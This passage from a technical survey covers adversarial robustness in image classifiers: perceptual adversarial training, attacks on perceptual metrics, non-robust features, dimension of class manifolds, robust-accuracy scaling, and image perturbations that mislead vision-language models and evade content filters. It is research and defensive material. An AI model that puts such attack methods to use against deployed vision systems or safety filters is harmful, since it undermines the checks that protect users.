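The correlation is high, but pairs at the same distance did not look equally different. At a distance of 0.5, the main limit in the tests, people called 9% of the pairs from the PGD-style attack "different" and 27% of those from LPA, compared with about 4% of identical pairs. So a fair number of people can see LPA's perturbations at this limit.

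### Accuracy against attacks left out of training

The next table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and the colour attack remaps the picture's colours. The last column counts only pictures that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial | Colour | All four |
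| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Adversarial, worst of all four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
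| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

PAT loses accuracy against pixel-norm attacks but gains much more against the spatial attack. It slightly outperforms training on all four attacks, which takes four times as long. The AlexNet version is the most robust overall, but its clean accuracy is 13 points below that of L2 training.

On ImageNet-100, the tests also included an attack on JPEG coefficients.

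| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 4.7 | JPEG | Spatial | Colour | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
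| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Here the AlexNet version matches or nearly matches L2 training in every column and is clearly better against the spatial and colour attacks. Training with the perceptual distance instead of L2 did not reduce clean accuracy, although both networks were more than 13 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinarily trained network.

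Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gains by comparing the test attacks' pixel distances with their LPIPS distances. The pixel distances varied enormously, so a limit high enough to include every attack would also allow very large changes. The LPIPS distances were similar, so one moderate limit covered most of the attacks.

On CIFAR-10, training against the spatial attack itself reached 53.9%, less than PAT. But doubling the attack's strength during training raised that figure to 76.1%, so part of PAT's advantage came from training on larger perturbations.

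PAT remains weak within its own threat model. Under LPA at a distance of 0.5, the two PAT networks correctly classified only 2.1% and 9.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and at most 2.4% of ImageNet-100 images. PAT does improve robustness to other attacks, but it does not make networks robust to every change that people overlook.

### Later tests on unseen perturbations

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences against nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths each. A ResNet-50 trained with PAT's fast attack reached the top three on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies how architecture, pretraining and training method affect robustness to perturbations absent from training, using 23 kinds of perturbation on six datasets.

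Purification, an alternative to adversarial training, tries to remove the perturbation before classifying the picture. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares the two and finds that purification generalised better than adversarial training, including PAT, to norms not seen in training. Adversarial training held up better when the attack algorithm changed but the norm did not. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead proposes to keep adapting a deployed network as new attacks appear, so that one round of training need not cover every attack.

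The same limit on generalisation appears in text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter trained on a few kinds of altered message. When tested on unseen but related alterations, it came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on the full set. It did markedly worse on alterations that worked differently, such as changes to the character encoding.

### Fooling the distance itself

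The main objection to PAT is that LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. These can be of two kinds, which affect training differently.

Some pictures look very different despite having a small LPIPS distance between them. Kettunen and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then pulled the photograph towards an unrelated one without exceeding that distance. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the result was on average 16 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy, and it looked very different. Training on a perceptual ball that contains such pictures could teach a classifier to ignore real changes, just as training on an oversized pixel ball can.

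Other pictures look the same as the original but are far from it under the metric, so PAT never trains on them. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took BAPPS examples on which everyone had agreed which of two distorted copies was closer to the original, and perturbed that copy by at most about 4/255 to make the metric rate the other one closer. PGD reversed 78% of the correct judgements of AlexNet-based LPIPS, but only 24% of those of plain L2. Before the attack, LPIPS had agreed with people on 92.4% of these examples and L2 on 79.7%. DISTS, a metric that compares overall texture and structure, was right on 91.3%, and PGD reversed only 21% of those judgements, so accuracy and resistance to attack need not conflict. However, changing a single pixel reversed 67% of them.

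Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, used the objection to design an attack on PAT. They trained a more robust version of LPIPS and limited the perturbations with it instead of the original, keeping the limit at 0.5. Accuracy of the AlexNet-based PAT network on CIFAR-10 fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under the PGD-style attack and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. But the robust version assigns much smaller values to the same perturbation, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the perturbations as invisible but report no test with people.

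However, PAT only needs a distance that tracks visibility better than a pixel norm does, and the results on spatial and colour attacks indicate that it has one. The human study also included images found by searching inside the LPIPS ball, and most people did not notice the changes. But that search was for classifier errors, not for the most visible change the limit permits, so the study does not rule out the failures that Kettunen and colleagues found.

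### Metrics that resist attack

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, rescalings and colour changes applied to both pictures. The same attack then produced an image only 3 times as far away as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times, and agreement with human choices stayed at about 69%. Similar averaging had failed to protect classifiers. They suggest it works here because an attacker has to control the activations throughout the network, not just its final output. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue also fell to about 26,000, so the ball is much less stretched.

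*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) describes a metric that doesn't need a trained network. It computes the features it compares by solving a least-squares problem for each image. The metric may still be possible to fool, since Ghildyal and Liu could also fool L2 and SSIM, which don't use trained networks either.

*LipSim* (2023) guarantees that a small L2 change to a picture can change the perceptual distance only slightly, because its features come from a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

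The strongest results come from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and the angle between its outputs for two pictures can be used as a distance. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP on ImageNet with L-infinity perturbations of 4/255. They tested it on NIGHTS, a set of human choices between larger synthetic pictures that differ in properties such as pose, colour and the number of objects. DreamSim, in the table below, combines three large networks and fits them to NIGHTS.

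| Metric | Agreement with people | Under L-infinity attack, 4/255 | Under L2 attack, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained, then fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

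Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it raised agreement with people by five points, and every other CLIP network they tested also improved. They suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect human judgement far more than those made with ordinary networks. Adversarial training can therefore produce a distance that weights pixels unequally, even when the ball that bounds the perturbations treats all pixels alike.

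The metric is also useful for filtering. When attackers perturbed pornographic pictures by up to 8/255 to make them look safe, a filter based on a robust CLIP caught 75.0% of them, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP.

On the BAPPS patches, the adversarially trained CLIP in the table agreed with people 74.1% of the time without an attack, but only 26.8% under the L-infinity attack, well below chance. An attacker can still reverse many of its judgements about small distortions, the kind a perceptual ball has to measure. Croce and colleagues tested their metrics on comparing, retrieving and filtering pictures, but left open whether PAT would work better with one of them in place of LPIPS.

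## How far a network's idea of a class exceeds the human one

Unlike adversarial training, ordinary training does not penalize a network for using patterns that mean nothing to people if they help predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such patterns do help, and that attacks often work by reversing them.

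### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

For a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every picture, within a permitted set, to make y · f as small as possible. Non-robust features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards features for being useful, whether or not they are robust.

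To test whether non-robust features matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues gave every training picture a target class. They used 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class, limiting the perturbation's L2 length to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They relabelled the perturbed picture with the target class, so a person might see a normal photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

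One version used random targets, and the other gave every class a fixed wrong target, so all the dog images received the same wrong label. The second data set is a nine-class version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
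| Perturbed, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more surprising result, because a network that had learned what dogs look like from those pictures would mislabel every test dog. The network in that row scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. For each training picture, they took an unrelated one and changed it until it produced the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The changed picture keeps mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures gave 85.40% clean accuracy and 21.85% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.5. Under the same attacks, ordinary training on the original pictures gave 0.0%, and adversarial training gave 70.90%. Changing the data alone therefore produced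 some robustness, though less than a third of what adversarial training achieved.

Non-robust features would also help explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task can learn the same features. Of five architectures, those that learned most from the pictures with fixed wrong targets were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network. It is less clear why people miss these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people's visual acuity is too limited, or that they cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture.

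### A linear model with two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough to solve, in which the two classes are equally common and pictures of class y come from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier is the sign of x · Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, the classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

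Suppose the first direction has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second predicts the label better, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. Its weight is 0.1/0.0025 = 40, compared with 1 for the first. But a change of only 0.2 turns its average value for one class into the average for the other.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from the class average to the boundary |
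| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First direction only | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| Most accurate | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 0.84 and 0.85 | 86.4% | 0.77 |

A natural way to measure distance in the data is in standard deviations along each direction. By that measure, a step of 0.1 along the second direction is twenty times as long as the same step along the first, although the two steps have equal L2 length. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, the loss an L2 attacker can add is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, which makes the two measures proportional.

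They also proved that training against L2 attacks replaces Σ with a blend of Σ and the identity matrix:

Σ_robust = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here λ depends on the size of the attack, and the last row of the table uses λ = 10. The blend makes the second direction look much noisier than it is, so the classifier relies on it less and loses accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior, a built-in preference for features that are hard to change as measured by L2 distance. Where L2 distance doesn't match human judgement, the prior is wrong too, even though the attacker in this model always finds the worst direction.

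### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the perturbations had added faint traces of ordinary visible features. He took ten linear features that provably withstand L2 changes of 0.25 and trained a linear classifier on them alone. The classifier trained on the random-target pictures reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures, so visible features account for some of the reported 63.3%. The one trained on pictures with fixed wrong targets scored 6.81%, below chance, which supports the original interpretation of the fixed-target version.

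In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar result without perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network carry information about that network, and that the adversarial experiment is a special case. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this information consists of features, and that the new network could not classify normal pictures well if those features were useless.

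The reply *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) limits the claim further. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained separately, still gave the right answer. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the intended wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations, the new network scored 2.5% on normal pictures, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Some adversarial examples close to a picture therefore contain nothing useful.

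He also built a task with no fragile features, in which pictures are nearly all black or all white and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never meant to rule them out. They argue that removing bugs would not be enough, because useful fragile features would remain. Smoothing that suppresses these useful features will usually lower clean accuracy, though smoothing that removes only useless sensitivity need not.

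### Sampling the images a network accepts

Non-robust features are patterns inside ordinary photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked instead at every possible image that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

all x with pixel values between 0 and 1 for which p(class | x) > 0.9

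The procedure for sampling a network's idea of a class starts with a noise image, each pixel drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It repeatedly moves the image along the gradient of log p(class | x) and clips any pixel that leaves that range, until p(class | x) passes 0.9. Each random start gives one sample.

They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes of the samples, the participation ratio is

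(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For two-pixel pictures with a variance of 5 along each axis, the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares is 100/50 = 2. With variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variation lies along one axis. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, but gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

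| Network | Pixels | Participation ratio of network's samples | Participation ratio of photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension is at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". The CLIP samples look like noise, and their dimension was about the same whether the caption was a string of random letters or "a photo of a bedroom".

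The CLIP test used a cut-off of 0.6 on the similarity between picture and caption, instead of a cut-off on probability. Photographs that match a simple caption score only about 0.3, so the comparison leaves out ordinary photographs of the class and covers only images that CLIP scores far higher.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples. If a class fills nearly all the directions of pixel space, every picture must lie close to it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

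(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Along each of these, the gap is the difference between two independent uniform numbers, whose square averages 1/6. The second term is the distance still to cover in the other directions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point.

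In the simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, or from about 22 to 7 in distance. A distance of 7 is still four times the longest perturbation allowed by an L-infinity radius of 8/255, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

The formula also shows that a class has to extend a long way in many directions before most pictures are close to it. A ball of radius 1 extends in all 3,072 directions, but its squared distance is still 468, hardly less than the 510 for a large ellipsoid with ten dimensions.

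To test the proposal, Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from the starting noise to the accepted set rose from near zero to about 600. They found the same trends on ImageNet but report no correlation coefficients.

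Only the most robust networks produced samples that people could recognise, and only for some classes. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and their participation ratios were 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and all the samples looked like noise. Samples from robust networks varied along fewer directions, but the main ones overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than chance would predict.

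### What the measured dimension depends on

People would accept more images than photographs alone. A photograph of a cat with faint noise added still shows a cat, and the noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of images people accept therefore has the full dimension in the strict mathematical sense, as does the set accepted by any network whose output changes continuously. The two measures describe how samples are spread, so their results depend on how one draws the samples.

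Faint noise makes little difference to the participation ratio. Suppose photographs of a class vary equally along ten directions, with a total variance of 200. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to every pixel raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.3. The ratio could be much higher if the human set were sampled as Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks, starting from noise and stopping as soon as a person could recognise a cat. It would be about 51 if recognition took an even blend of photograph and noise, and about 530, more than the most robust networks reach, if 30% photograph were enough. The paper compares networks with photographs, not with human judgements collected in this way.

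The starting noise has an even larger effect on the figure for fragile networks. Their samples barely move before the probability passes 0.9, so they are still almost pure noise. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples to check the estimates, and that many samples of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, close to the measured 3,060. Starting from photographs of other classes would probably give the same network a ratio near 10, because those samples would hardly move either.

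This casts more doubt on the number than on the conclusion. If a tiny change makes a network classify almost any noise image as a cat, the network does classify far more images as cats than people do. But the participation ratio then partly measures how far the search had to move, as does the distance that Salvatore and colleagues compare it with. Some of the correlation between the two would therefore appear even if dimension had no effect of its own.

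The threshold of 0.9 may add to this. When robust networks classify a test image correctly, they typically give that class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. An image must therefore be unusually extreme to reach the threshold on a robust network, so the search takes longer than on an ordinary network, where typical images reach it.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from photographs. The distances correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter, so the link between robustness and distance doesn't depend on starting from noise. They do not report the dimension from photographs. They found that the ranking of networks stayed the same as they added samples.

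None of the 18 networks was trained to have a low dimension, which makes the pattern more interesting, but adversarial training could produce both low dimension and robustness without one causing the other. A direct test would reduce the dimension by some other means and then attack the network. Without such a test, the claim that robustness requires human-like dimension remains a hypothesis.

Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features cannot be the only cause, since robust networks compress the whole accepted set instead of ignoring particular features. The two accounts seem largely compatible. A network that stops relying on thousands of fragile patterns needs larger changes to the starting noise before it becomes confident, and those changes would also make its samples less like that noise.

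### Robust accuracy in late 2026

The best networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures for a large WideResNet trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The previous record under AutoAttack was 71.07%. In Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, MeanSparse, a modified network of the same design, has the top figure of 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench.

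The 98 CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's L-infinity comparison date from 2024 or earlier and average 53.44% robust accuracy. The 30 ImageNet networks average 46.69% with perturbations of up to 4/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss on a mix of clean and attacked pictures. For synthetic data as good as real photographs, it is

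loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is here the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. Converted into accuracy, this limit is about 90%. Coming close to it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. Their largest runs used somewhat more than 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates very far.

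People also mislabel some of the attacked pictures. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had mislabelled. Assuming people would label all the others correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The three were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the clean versions of the same 2,629 pictures, so the attack had changed what they saw. This agrees with the earlier finding that perturbations made with robust networks also affect people.

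The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points with or without them, so invalid pictures do not explain it.

The human figure is only a rough upper bound on human robust accuracy, because there were just three raters, they knew the project, and the attack targeted the network instead of their vision. Its close match with the predicted limit of 90% may be partly chance.

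*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a broader comparison of 36 vision models, found that ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4%, though people still did better than the models. The attacks included random noise, masks and changes of style, but no gradient search, so the results are weak evidence about the worst direction.

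### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures usually process the picture with a trained image network first, often a version of CLIP, and they inherit its sensitivity. In tests reported in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025), small perturbations reduced an ordinary open model's performance to almost nothing, while a similar model with extensive adversarial training kept much of its performance.

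Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped little unless the model was already somewhat robust. After adversarial training of the image network alone, longer reasoning gave a significant further gain. An attacker could make an ordinary model call a football a cube just by adding something like noise, but had to redraw the ball with flat sides and corners to fool the most robust model.

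Vision-language models without adversarial training thus remained highly sensitive in 2025. These tests predate the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much those models have improved against gradient-based image attacks.
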